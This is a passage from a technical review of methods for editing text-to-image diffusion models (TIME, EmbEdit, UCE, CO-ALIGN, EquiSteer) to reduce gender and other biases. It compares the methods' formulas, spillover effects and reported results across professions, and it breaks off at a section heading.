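TIME generalises to other prompts through the inner product between vectors. The vector for "roses" in "a vase of roses" differs a little from the one in "a pack of roses", but their inner product is high, so the roses in the vase turn blue too. The inner product also causes *spillover*, a change in a concept the edit did not target. If "poppy" has a high inner product with "roses", it receives much of the same shift towards blue.

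In this one-token case, the neighbour receives 80% of the edited word's shift at every value of λ, so λ controls the edit's strength but not its selectivity. A higher λ helps only if the weakened shift still changes the roses but not the poppies. Gandikota and colleagues similarly criticise the λ term for protecting all vectors equally, and note that an edit that makes doctors female might do the same to teachers. Their method adds a list of concepts to preserve. *MIST* (2024), another cross-attention edit, also warns of effects on surrounding concepts.

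Because v* − Wc equals W(c* − c), a linear change to the prompt embedding could produce the same keys and values as TIME. The table assumes vectors of length 1. With longer vectors, λ must be larger to weaken the edit, and λ ranges from 0.01 to 1,000,000 in Orgad and colleagues' experiments.

### Tests on everyday objects

To test the method, Orgad and colleagues compiled TIMED, a dataset of 147 edits. Each entry has a source prompt, a destination prompt, five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", "a puppy" and "a bulldog" should turn green, while "a cat" and "a wolf" should stay the same. They dropped 43 entries because the unedited model could not reliably generate the destination even when the prompt described it, which left 104.

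The TIME evaluation generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to classify each one as closer to the source or the destination text. *Efficacy* is the share of images for the source prompt that show the new attribute, and *generality* is the same share for related prompts. *Specificity* is the share of images for neighbouring prompts that do not show the new attribute.

| Measure | Unedited | TIME | Attribute written into the prompt |
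|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edit usually works on its own prompt and often on related ones, but it also changes the images generated from many neighbouring prompts. CLIP assigned about 10% of images from neighbouring prompts to the new attribute before the edit and 32% after it.

General image quality stayed about the same. Orgad and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions of everyday photographs and compared them with real photographs using FID, a distance between image statistics (lower is better). FID went from 12.67 to 12.10, and a score for how well images match their captions fell slightly, from 31.24 to 30.88. These figures are weak evidence about spillover, since most of the captions are unrelated to the edited word.

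In a smaller test on eight separate entries, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 cut generality from 67.8% to 33.1% but raised specificity only from 65.4% to 74.5%. Editing only the value matrices, with λ at 0.1, gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity, so editing the key matrices as well contributes some of the generalisation and some of the spillover.

The choice of classifier affects the scores but not the overall result. Arad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TIME, repeated the test with a larger version of CLIP and measured 83.2% efficacy, 64.1% generality and 76.0% specificity. The unedited model's specificity was also higher with this classifier, at 95.7%, so editing lowered it by 20 points instead of 22.

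Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, object to the either/or comparison because it counts an image as a success if it fits the destination slightly better than the source, even when it fits neither well. They propose a minimum similarity score instead, based on images the unedited model generates from the destination prompt. In a test on edits that changed who holds a public role, this criterion agreed better with the labels of a separate vision-language model. TIME's efficacy and generality may therefore be somewhat lower than reported. The objection matters less for gender, where the classifier only has to tell men from women.

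*ReFACT* edits a layer of the text encoder instead of the cross-attention matrices. It did better than TIME on all three measures, with 98.2% efficacy, 88.0% generality and 79.2% specificity, but it was worse than TIME at changing a single facial feature because it tended to alter the whole face. TIME also needs source and destination prompts that share words, so Arad and colleagues had to adapt it for edits such as changing "the Prince of Wales" from Charles to William. Its efficacy on these edits was only 52.2%, and some of the images were incoherent.

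### Tests on professions

Orgad and colleagues edited gender associations for 35 professions. The source prompt named the profession, as in "a CEO", and the destination prompt added the gender that the model rarely showed, as in "a female CEO". They aimed for a partial shift, because a full one would replace one default with the other. For each profession, they ran a binary search for the λ that brought images for a prompt like "a photo of a CEO" close to an even split between men and women. They then tested the edited model on five other prompts, such as "a CEO laughing" and "a painting of a CEO". The chosen λ ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers, whom the model almost always showed as women, to 1,000,000 for clerks, whose images were already fairly balanced.

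The average parity gap fell from 0.57 to 0.28 on the 2d scale, which means that the professions went from about 28 percentage points away from an even split to 14. The results varied widely between professions:

| Profession | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% |
| Construction worker | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Nurse | 100.0% | 92.0% |
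| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% |
| Designer | 52.0% | 33.6% |

Farmers and housekeepers ended up nearly balanced, while construction workers and nurses hardly changed. The edit overcorrected for lawyers and teachers, so that most teachers were now men. Of the eight professions that had a gap of 0.2 or less before the edit, six, including designer, had a larger gap afterwards.

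Part of the problem is that a λ chosen using one sentence may not suit others. Orgad and colleagues found that "a painting of a designer" produced 76% women and "a designer laughing" 16%. No single shift can balance both, and an average near 50% can result from large skews in opposite directions.

Prompts that specified a gender mostly kept working after the edit. When the edit pushed a profession towards men, prompts that asked for a woman still produced one in 99.7% of images, compared with 100% before. When it pushed a profession towards women, prompts that asked for a man produced one in 88.4% of images, compared with 94% before. The one-token formula may explain why the damage was limited. "A male CEO" and "a female CEO" should have similar inner products with the edited vector, so the edit should push both towards women by about the same amount and leave them about as far apart as before.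 Chuang and colleagues' calibration, by contrast, deliberately brings the two together.

The edit's effect can also depend on context. After Orgad and colleagues edited "physician", the change extended to neurologists and surgeons, but "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. If a random gender were added to each prompt instead, some prompts would specify a pregnant man.

### Several edits at once

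A provider would want to correct many professions in one model, and the formula allows this because both sums can include the tokens of all the edits. But when Orgad and colleagues edited all the professions together, the gap fell only from 0.57 to 0.48. They had to use one λ for every profession, which may explain part of the weaker result, but they mainly blame spillover between professions, which was strongest among those with the same stereotype. For example, making software developers more female also made CEOs more female. The researchers leave open whether this is a fault, since the spillover reduces a second skew, but it makes the result hard to control. A λ that suits developers alone is too weak or too strong once the edits for CEOs and lawyers add their own shifts.

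Gandikota and colleagues obtained a similar result when they tested TIME on 35 professions. The gap fell from 0.67 to 0.44, or to 0.31 when they added their preservation term.

The same weakness appeared with objects when Orgad and colleagues applied 82 of the TIMED edits together, with λ at 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity was only 47%, so more than half of the images for neighbouring prompts showed an attribute they should not have had.

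### Adjusting the word's own vector

In *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) describe a later method that avoids this kind of spillover by editing a token's input vector, which the text encoder looks up before mixing in any context. They first checked whether these vectors contain associations, and found that a simple classifier given only an object's input vector could tell typically red objects from typically yellow ones with 90% accuracy.

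EmbEdit changes only the input vector of the target word, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To make "bear" mean "polar bear", it adjusts the vector until the encoder's output for "bear" is close to its output for "polar bear". It usually stops when 20% or 30% of the original distance between the two outputs remains. This requires a short optimisation instead of a formula, but all other weights stay the same, and a prompt that does not contain the word produces exactly the same image as before.

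He and colleagues compared this with TIME on the 104 TIMED entries:

| Measure | Unedited | TIME | EmbEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 11.0% | 87.2% | 93.2% |
| Generality | 12.0% | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Specificity | 88.6% | 66.5% | 77.1% |

The figures for TIME are close to the original ones. EmbEdit did better on all three measures, but its specificity still fell by 11 points, which is odd because it doesn't edit other words. Presumably some of the neighbouring prompts share a token with the edited phrase. He and colleagues describe a case where changing "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" alters the vectors of both "ice" and "cream", so images of "a bucket of ice" turn reddish. Spillover in EmbEdit depends on whether two phrases share a word, while in TIME it depends on how similar two vectors are.

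The difference was largest when He and colleagues applied edits one after another to the same model. After a series of TIME edits, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL produced only speckled noise. A likely reason is that the λ term keeps each new matrix close to the previous edited one instead of the original, so the changes build up. EmbEdit kept an efficacy of 96.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although for this test the researchers had removed 27 entries they considered unsuitable.

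An expanded version of the paper, *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), adds a comparison with UCE, Gandikota and colleagues' method. It also applies EmbEdit to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers for TIME to edit. The gender test uses 144 images for each of six professions, and the table shows the percentage of women.

| Profession | Unedited | TIME | UCE | EmbEdit |
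|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 77.1 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 49.3 |
| CEO | 5.6 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Teacher | 80.6 | 24.2 | 70.4 | 57.6 |
| Lawyer | 29.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Housekeeper | 97.2 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 43.8 |
| Farmer | 3.5 | 48.4 | 31.0 | 55.6 |

On the 2d scale, the average gap was 0.308 for TIME, 0.385 for UCE and 0.121 for EmbEdit. The paper gives 0.598 for the unedited model, but the percentages in the table work out to 0.72, so all three methods improved the balance by more than the paper reports. He and colleagues say that EmbEdit did better than the other two for every profession, but TIME was closer than EmbEdit to an even split for farmers.

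EmbEdit's lead over TIME depends heavily on how well TIME was tuned. Orgad and colleagues' results for TIME on the same six professions average 0.17, much closer to EmbEdit's 0.121. Most of the difference between the two tests of TIME comes from the generated images of housekeepers, which showed women 56% of the time in the original test and 87% in the new one.

In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four professions, EmbEdit reduced the gap from 0.815 to 0.315, while Chuang and colleagues' calibration matrix reduced it to 0.553. However, He and colleagues set EmbEdit's strength by hand for each profession, while the calibration matrix is the same for all of them. When they replaced the manual settings with an automatic rule in the six-profession test, EmbEdit's gap rose from 0.121 to 0.442. With that rule, women made up only 17% of the generated hairdressers but still 92% of the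 housekeepers.

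## Rewriting many associations at once: Unified Concept Editing

When TIME edited several professions together, changes to one affected others, and all of them had to share one λ. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) addresses both problems. Gandikota and colleagues, including Orgad and Belinkov, who had also worked on TIME, released it as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2024. UCE edits the same key and value matrices with a similar formula, but it lets the user list concepts that should stay the same and gives each edited concept its own strength.

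### The edit list and the preserve list

The edit list contains the concepts to change, each with a vector c_i and a target value v_i*. The preserve list contains the concepts to protect, each with a vector p_j. For a concept with several tokens, UCE uses the vector of the last token. For example, it represents "construction worker" with the vector for "worker", which also reflects the preceding word "construction".

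If W is the existing value matrix, UCE looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ ‖W′p_j − Wp_j‖².

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts still are from their targets. The second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved from their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ (W′c_i − v_i*)c_iᵀ + Σ (W′p_j − Wp_j)p_jᵀ = 0,

and collecting the terms that contain W′ gives the solution:

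W′ = (Σ v_i*c_iᵀ + Σ Wp_jp_jᵀ)(Σ c_ic_iᵀ + Σ p_jp_jᵀ)⁻¹.

The same solution applies to the key matrices, with keys in place of values. Once the targets are known, computing all the new matrices takes less than a minute and, according to Gandikota and colleagues, requires no training data or gradient descent.

The matrix in the second bracket has an inverse only if the listed vectors together span every dimension of the text vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768 dimensions, and each listed vector adds at most one, so a few dozen professions are not enough. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial vectors to the preserve list, one of length 1 along each coordinate axis. For such a vector e, the product eeᵀ has a single 1 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so together the products add the identity matrix I to the bracket, or λI if each has weight λ.

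If the preserve list contains nothing but these artificial vectors, the solution becomes

W′ = (λW + Σ v_i*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ c_ic_iᵀ)⁻¹,

which is TIME's formula. TIME is thus the special case of UCE that protects the axes of the text space and no actual concepts. Gandikota and colleagues interpret TIME's identity matrix as a substitute for the statistics of all the concepts the model knows. It can only be a rough one, because it treats every direction alike, while the vectors of real words are close together in some directions and sparse in others.

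UCE also generalises MEMIT, a method for changing many facts in a language model at once. MEMIT's formula gives the change to the matrix instead of the new matrix:

W′ − W = Σ (v_i* − Wc_i)c_iᵀM⁻¹, with M = Σ c_ic_iᵀ + Σ p_jp_jᵀ + λI.

In this version, only the edited concepts contribute a shift, v_i* − Wc_i. The concepts on the preserve list appear only in M, which determines how much of each shift reaches other vectors.

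### A separate strength for each concept

TIME's target is the value of another prompt, such as "a female CEO", and λ decides how far the word moves towards it. UCE puts the strength into the target itself:

v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the vectors of attribute words such as "male" and "female", and each α is the amount of that attribute to add or, if negative, to subtract. Each profession has its own values of α, so one solution can shift "carpenter" a lot and "lawyer" only a little. λ no longer has to control the strength of the edit, so it can stay small.

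The sum can include any number of attributes, so the method can be used for race as well as gender, whereas TIME moves a concept towards a single destination. Extra attributes change the target but not M, which depends only on the edited and preserved vectors. Correcting race together with gender therefore does not change the fraction of a profession's shift that reaches its neighbours.

UCE can make other kinds of edit by using different targets. To remove an artist's style, it gives the artist's name the value of a general word such as "art". To suppress nudity, it gives "nudity" the value of the empty prompt. A single solution can combine all these edits, which is why Gandikota and colleagues call the method unified.

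UCE balances only the attributes that the user names. Vardhana (2026), in *Fully Unsupervised Self debiasing of Text to Image Diffusion Models*, objects that supervised corrections mostly address well-known, predefined biases, such as gender and race, and that this is restrictive for free-form image generation. The objection applies to UCE. If all the generated doctors were about the same age, UCE would leave that unchanged until someone added age to the list.

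### Searching for the right strength

The formula gives the best matrix for a chosen α, but it cannot give the α that leads to an even split, because the split depends on how the whole denoiser responds. Gandikota and colleagues therefore find α by trial and error:

1. Generate images for every profession on the edit list, and use CLIP to count how often each attribute appears.
2. If every share is within five percentage points of its target, move the profession to the preserve list.
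3. For each remaining profession, set α in proportion to the difference between the current and desired shares, and compute new target keys and values.
4. Solve for the new matrices and return to the first step, until the edit list is empty.

Each round starts from the latest matrices, so a profession's shifts add up over several rounds. Once a profession moves to the preserve list, the formula protects its corrected value, rather than its original one, from later edits. Moving it to the list also saves time, because the search no longer has to generate images for it.

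The third step of the printed algorithm appears to have a sign error. It sets α to η × (current share − desired share), where η is the step size. If 90% of the generated doctors are men and the target is 50%, a positive η gives α = 0.4η for "male" and −0.4η for "female", which would make the next batch even more male. The subtraction has to be reversed for the search to work. Gandikota and colleagues kept the line in the 2024 version. In both versions, the algorithm also adds the attribute vectors to the target without first multiplying them by W, although the formula for the target includes that step. An implementation based on the pseudocode has to correct both lines.

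The search also makes a gender correction slower than a single closed-form edit, because each round requires a new batch of images for every unfinished profession. Orgad and colleagues' binary search for λ similarly slowed TIME's gender edits, but UCE can adjust many professions in the same round and respond to spillover between them.

### What preservation costs

Protecting one concept can increase the edit's effect on another concept that is on neither list. This follows from the formula, as the two-dimensional example below shows. The numbers in the example are calculated, not measured from a model.

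Let the edited concept be the unit vector c = (0.8, 0.6), and let two other concepts be the unit vectors x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). The inner product with c is 0.8 for x and 0.6 for y, so x is closer to c. When only c is on the edit list, the output for any vector z moves by cᵀM⁻¹z times the full shift v* − Wc.

When the preserve list is empty and λ is negligible, these fractions equal the inner products. The edited concept receives the full shift, x receives 80% of it and y receives 60%, as in TIME.

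If the user now puts x on the preserve list, the edit can no longer change how the matrix maps the first coordinate, because x lies entirely along it. The edited concept must still shift by the full amount, and that shift can come only from its second coordinate, 0.6. The matrix therefore has to add 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the full shift for each unit of the second coordinate. Since y has exactly one unit, its shift rises from 60% to 167% of the full amount, which is more than the shift in the concept the user wanted to edit.

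Regularization with a larger λ softens this effect:

| λ | Preserve list | Edited concept c | Neighbour x | Neighbour y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Empty | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Near 0 | x | 100% | 0% | 167% |
| 0.1 | Empty | 91% | 73% | 55% |
| 0.1 | x | 81% | 14% | 116% |
| 1 | Empty | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | x | 40% | 24% | 36% |

At λ = 1, preserving x raises the effect on y only from 30% to 36%, but x still receives 24%. Some of this softening is temporary, because the edited concept receives only 40% of its shift. The search would increase α until the profession was balanced, which would also increase the effects on x and y. In the end, x would receive 59% of the edited concept's shift and y would receive 88%. Without a preserve list, those figures would be 80% and 60% at any λ.

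The weight of the preserve list also matters. Other developers have adapted UCE's code, for example in Vision Unlearning's *vision_unlearning.unlearner.uce_sd_erase*, which removes objects and artistic styles. The settings in another adaptation, ramailotech's *Train Config*, use a weight of 1 for edited concepts and 0.1 each for preserved concepts and regularization. In the example, these weights would give c 87% of the shift, x 51% and y 77%, so x would receive about half of the shift despite being on the preserve list. With vectors longer than 1, the same regularization has less influence, and the results are closer to those for a λ near 0.

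More generally, when λ is negligible, the edit uses the part of c that no combination of preserved vectors can reproduce. This part shrinks as the preserved concepts become more similar to c. If the inner product of c and x were 0.95 instead of 0.8, y would receive 3.2 times the full shift. However, a well-chosen preserve list can also protect some unlisted concepts that resemble preserved ones. A third neighbour at (0.96, 0.28), close to x, would receive 94% of the shift without the list and 47% with it.

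A space with 768 dimensions leaves much more room than one with two, and few words will lie exactly in the direction that the preserved concepts leave open. But the search adds each profession to the preserve list once it is balanced, and profession vectors are often similar, so the last professions to reach balance have the least room left. They probably also need some of the largest shifts, because they are likely to be among the most skewed.

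### Results for gender

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on professions from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender stereotypes in language. They report 35 professions, although their full table lists 36. For each profession, they generated 250 images, sorted them by gender with CLIP, and measured the parity gap on the 2d scale. They compared UCE with TIME, TIME plus their preservation term, Debias-VL (the calibration matrix that Chuang and colleagues apply to the prompt embedding), and Concept Algebra, which changes the denoiser's predictions during generation. The table shows the overall averages and eight of the professions.

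| Profession | Unedited | Debias-VL | Concept Algebra | TIME | TIME with preservation | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Carpenter | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Secretary | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
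| Developer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average, all professions | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Before editing, the professions were on average about 34 percentage points away from an even gender split. UCE reduced this gap to 11 points. It also worked on construction workers and carpenters, whose images remained almost entirely male under Debias-VL. Debias-VL, which uses a matrix computed from prompts alone, reduced the average gap by only 18%, close to the 14% and 21% that Chuang and colleagues found in their own tests on other professions.

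The preservation term seems to account for a little more than half of UCE's lead over TIME. TIME's average gap is 0.22 larger than UCE's, and adding the term to TIME removes 0.13 of that. The remaining 0.09 must come from UCE's other changes, mainly the adjustable targets and the search for a separate strength for each profession. This split may depend on how well Gandikota and colleagues tuned each version.

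UCE also did less damage to professions that were already fairly balanced. TIME increased the gap for nine of the 36 professions, TIME with preservation for six, and UCE for three (clerk, counselor and writer). This is good evidence that UCE reduces spillover between the edited professions, which was the main problem with TIME's joint edits.

UCE's lead is less consistent for individual professions. It had the smallest gap of the five methods for 14 of the 36 and tied for the smallest on one more. TIME with preservation did better than UCE on another 14, including nurses and CEOs. UCE's better average comes largely from avoiding very large gaps. Its largest was 0.51, for developers, while TIME with preservation had gaps of 0.76 for clerks and 0.79 for cleaners.

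Many professions edited with UCE also fail to meet the search's own stopping rule. A profession leaves the edit list once it is within five percentage points of an even split, meaning a gap below 0.10, but only ten of the 36 ended with a gap of 0.10 or less. With 250 images per profession, a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance, which is too small to explain the average of 0.22. The clearest case is counselors, whose gap was 0.06 before editing. The search should have moved them to the preserve list in the first round, but they finished at 0.40. Either the images in the search gave a misleading count, or later edits changed counselors even though they were on the preserve list. The algorithm never rechecks a profession after moving it to that list, so it would not detect such a change.

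Gandikota and colleagues used CLIP both to guide the search and to score the results. If CLIP misclassifies some images of a profession, the search targets the wrong balance and the scores won't show the error. Their reported gaps for UCE average 0.27 across six professions. For the same professions, He and colleagues later measured an average gap of 0.385, although the unedited models had almost the same gap in both studies.

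The test was also limited to professions on the edit list, so it does not measure how much UCE changes unlisted professions, where some effects could grow, as in the example above. Gandikota and colleagues also report no results for explicit prompts such as "a male doctor", which Orgad and colleagues had tested with TIME.

### Race and combined edits

For race, Gandikota and colleagues compared images from the original and edited models by eye, using the same prompts and starting noise. The edited models' examples show more varied groups of librarians, bakers, managers and doctors. They show that one formula can handle more than two categories, but without a count, nobody can tell how close the shares came to the target or how often the edit failed. The categories are also unclear, because the list contains both "American Indian" and "Native American", which usually refer to the same people.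 The researchers also warn that attributes can compound, so balancing one may leave a skew in another.

In a further test, Gandikota and colleagues combined the gender correction with the removal of artistic styles and the suppression of nudity. The average gender gap was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for the gender correction alone. They describe the two results as similar, which is reasonable given the unedited gap of 0.67. Adding the other edits narrowed the gap for some professions, such as doctors (from 0.20 to 0.09), and widened it for others, such as cooks (from 0.03 to 0.14).

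The code now supports generators other than the one UCE was designed for. In its documentation, Gandikota and colleagues give a command for balancing gender in SDXL. They also offer experimental support for FLUX, but their example commands for that model cover only removing and suppressing concepts. The formula works for any linear layer that receives the listed vectors. In FLUX, however, the text vectors also come to depend on the image, so protecting a word's vector at one layer does not keep the word's contribution at later layers unchanged.

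### How many edits the matrices can hold

Gandikota and colleagues looked for UCE's limit by removing more and more artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. After each edit, they generated images for ordinary captions unrelated to the removed artists. The table shows FID (lower is better), a CLIP score for how well the images match their captions (higher is better), and LPIPS, which measures how much an image differs visually from the one the unedited model makes with the same noise.

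| Artists removed | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

Image quality stays close to the original up to about 100 edits, although the images increasingly differ from those the unedited model would have made. By 500 edits, quality has collapsed.

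The collapse probably depended on the proportion of artists on the edit and preserve lists, not just the number of dimensions. The two lists always totalled 1,000 artists, more than the 768 dimensions available, so the formula could not fit them all exactly even when it removed only a few. Each removed artist pulls part of the text space towards a general word such as "art", and each preserved artist holds part of it in place. As the preserve list shrank, the pull probably spread to ordinary words, which were on neither list.

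A gender correction for 36 professions is well below this limit, and it usually moves each word less than a removal does. But modest edits can add up. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the combined edit with 100 artists, 35 professions and the suppression of unsafe content, which already exceeds the 100 edits at which caption matching began to decline. A provider that also wanted to correct phrases such as "successful person" would have to make those edits in the same matrices.

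## The case for correcting both components, or correcting during generation

Most of the methods described so far correct a single component, either the prompt embedding or the key and value matrices, and apply the same correction to every image. In July 2026, Mansi and colleagues argued that correcting one component leaves it mismatched with the other. The same month, Gaintseva and colleagues argued that a fixed correction is applied to explicit prompts, which do not need it, as well as to the neutral ones that need it.

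### CO-ALIGN: training both components

Mansi and colleagues conclude that neither Stable Diffusion's text encoder nor its denoiser can safely be changed alone, because the denoiser was trained on that encoder's skewed output. Editing only the text side gives the denoiser embeddings unlike those it was trained on, and the images may show nothing recognisable. If only the denoiser is edited, the encoder's remaining skew undoes part of the correction. Their method, CO-ALIGN, therefore trains both components.

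CO-ALIGN first measures how strongly each component links concepts such as "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse". The result is a *concept graph*, which gives a similarity for every pair. For the text encoder, the similarity is the cosine similarity between the average token vectors of the two phrases.

The denoiser has no single vector for "nurse", so CO-ALIGN builds one from the cross-attention layers. Each layer contains several heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel with their own parts of the query, key and value matrices. For each concept, the method:

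1. generates an image from the concept's name and scores the match between image and name with CLIP;
2. calculates how much a small change in each weight would change that score, and averages the absolute values within each head;
3. keeps the values that lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and sets the rest to zero.

The remaining numbers show which heads matter most for the concept. Two concepts count as similar if they depend on the same heads. This is a rough measure of association because absolute values discard the direction of each effect, so two concepts could depend on the same heads in opposite directions and still count as similar.

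The aim of training is to make "nurse" equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse". CO-ALIGN uses a ranking loss, which depends on the order of the similarities. If A_j and A_k are the similarities of two phrases to "nurse", the loss compares them with

σ((A_k − A_j)/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is 0.05. If "female nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 and "male nurse" 0.8, the comparison gives 0.88 in favour of "female nurse". Equal similarities give 0.5, which is a tie. Adding up the comparisons gives each phrase a rank that varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can move the ranks towards a tie. A second loss, the anchor loss, penalises changes to "male nurse" and "female nurse", so that "nurse" does most of the moving.

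Mansi and colleagues train the text encoder first. They then freeze it and train the denoiser's query, key and value matrices so that the denoiser adapts to the new embeddings. The first stage took about five minutes and the second about three hours on one A100 GPU. In their examples, training the encoder alone produced incoherent images, and the second stage restored coherence.

Neither loss measures how many men and women appear in the generated images, so Wang and Specia's objection to the calibration matrix applies here too. A concept can be equally similar to its male and female versions without the model generating both equally often.

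### CO-ALIGN's results on four occupations

In practice, the images were balanced. Mansi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 500 faces for each of four occupations (nurse, doctor, firefighter and receptionist), then sorted them with FairFace, a classifier trained on a demographically balanced set of photographs. The table shows Fairness Discrepancy, where lower is better, for the unedited model, CO-ALIGN and DiffLens, an earlier method that suppresses individual features inside the denoiser.

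| Attribute | Unedited | DiffLens | CO-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.043 |

Fairness Discrepancy has the same form as the L2 distance that Chuang and colleagues use, but it averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels. If the classifier is nearly certain about each face, dividing the score by √2 gives the distance from an even gender split. By that estimate, CO-ALIGN reduced the distance from about 40 percentage points to 2, close to what a perfectly balanced generator would score by chance with 500 images. The 30% improvement in fairness that the paper reports over DiffLens amounts to one percentage point for gender, though the advantage for race is much larger.

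Image quality also improved. FID against real portrait photographs fell from 120 to about 99 on average. Part of this gain may come from the balancing itself, since a more varied set of faces can resemble a varied set of photographs more closely even if no single picture looks better.

To measure incoherence, Mansi and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify each image as showing the requested occupation, a male or female version of it, or none of these. They counted "none" as incoherent, so a clear portrait would count as incoherent if the prompt requested a nurse and the person didn't look like one. They report in one place that their method produced 88% fewer incoherent images than the unedited model, but elsewhere they describe the two as comparable.

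CO-ALIGN can also change concepts it does not target. In a separate experiment on removing nudity, Mansi and colleagues trained two sexual terms to be closer to "nudity", so that a later edit would remove them too. Four related terms also moved closer, by 0.15 to 0.22 in the denoiser's graph. Before any removal, the share of images for "shirtless" that a vision-language model flagged as nudity rose from 40% to 60%. This effect helps with removal but would be spillover in a gender correction. The full training objective includes a term to preserve other concepts, but the researchers switched it off in their experiments.

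The evidence covers only four occupations and one generator from 2022, and it does not include prompts that specify gender, such as "a male nurse". Extending the method to SDXL or to transformer-based generators would require a new way of building the denoiser's graph.

### EquiSteer: an attribute for each image

EquiSteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the denoiser is generating an image, without changing the embedding or the weights.

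The method first computes *steering vectors*, directions in a layer's output that correspond to an attribute. For gender, Gaintseva and colleagues combine nine pairs of subjects, such as "a boy" and "a girl", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" or "with kittens". The contrast between the resulting 126 pairs of prompts gives one vector for each gender at every layer and denoising step. None of these prompts mentions a profession. For each new image, EquiSteer then works as follows:

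1. **Gate.** At the first denoising step, it takes the output of one chosen layer and calculates the dot product of each image position with each steering vector. If the largest value for any attribute exceeds a threshold, it treats the prompt as explicit and generates the image normally.
2. **Draw.** Otherwise, it picks an attribute at random, with equal probabilities.
3. **Remove.** At every layer and step, it projects all the attribute directions out of the output.
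4. **Inject.** It adds the steering vector of the chosen attribute and rescales the result to its original length.

Before rescaling, the last two steps change an output vector o to

o′ = (I − UUᵀ)o + αs_a,

where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the attribute directions, and s_a is the steering vector for the chosen attribute. The strength α is the average signal that explicit prompts produce at the same layer. An injected "female" should therefore be about as strong as one that the user had written into the prompt.

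The gate's threshold is halfway between the average signals for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a cleaner", and explicit ones, such as "a photo of a male cleaner". A neutral prompt with a strong stereotype also produces a strong signal, so the gate can misclassify it as explicit and leave it uncorrected. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions.

### Why a random push is easier to tune

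With a fixed edit, the starting noise still determines whether an image shows a man or a woman, so the edit has to bring the profession close to the point where the noise produces men and women equally often. A random push toward one gender determines the result itself, and can be strong enough to override most of the noise.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the noise contributes a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the image shows a woman if that number plus the profession's lean is above zero. Orgad and colleagues measured the unedited shares in the table, and the other columns are calculated from the model. The fixed push is set to balance CEOs exactly.

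| Profession | Women, unedited | Fixed push of 1.75 towards women | Random push of 3.5 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0% | 50% | 48% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 88% | 50% |
| Construction worker | 1.6% | 35% | 46% |

The fixed push works only for the profession it was tuned for, so TIME and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) search for a separate strength for each profession. The random push comes close to balance for all three professions with a single setting, even without removing the existing bias first.

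The comparison reverses for explicit prompts, where the fixed push does less harm. If "a male CEO" produces a man in 99.9% of images, the fixed push lowers that to 91% in this model, while the random push lowers it to 67%. A method that picks an attribute at random for each image therefore needs a gate much more than a fixed edit does.

Tests by Gaintseva and colleagues show the same problem. Removal without a gate caused the low score of 0.230 on prompts that asked for a man. The researchers call this score recall, but it is a distance from 0.5, so about 73% of the images showed a man, not 23%. When prompts asked for a woman, about 89% of the images showed one. Adding the gate raised both shares to about 99%.

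### How much EquiSteer improves the balance

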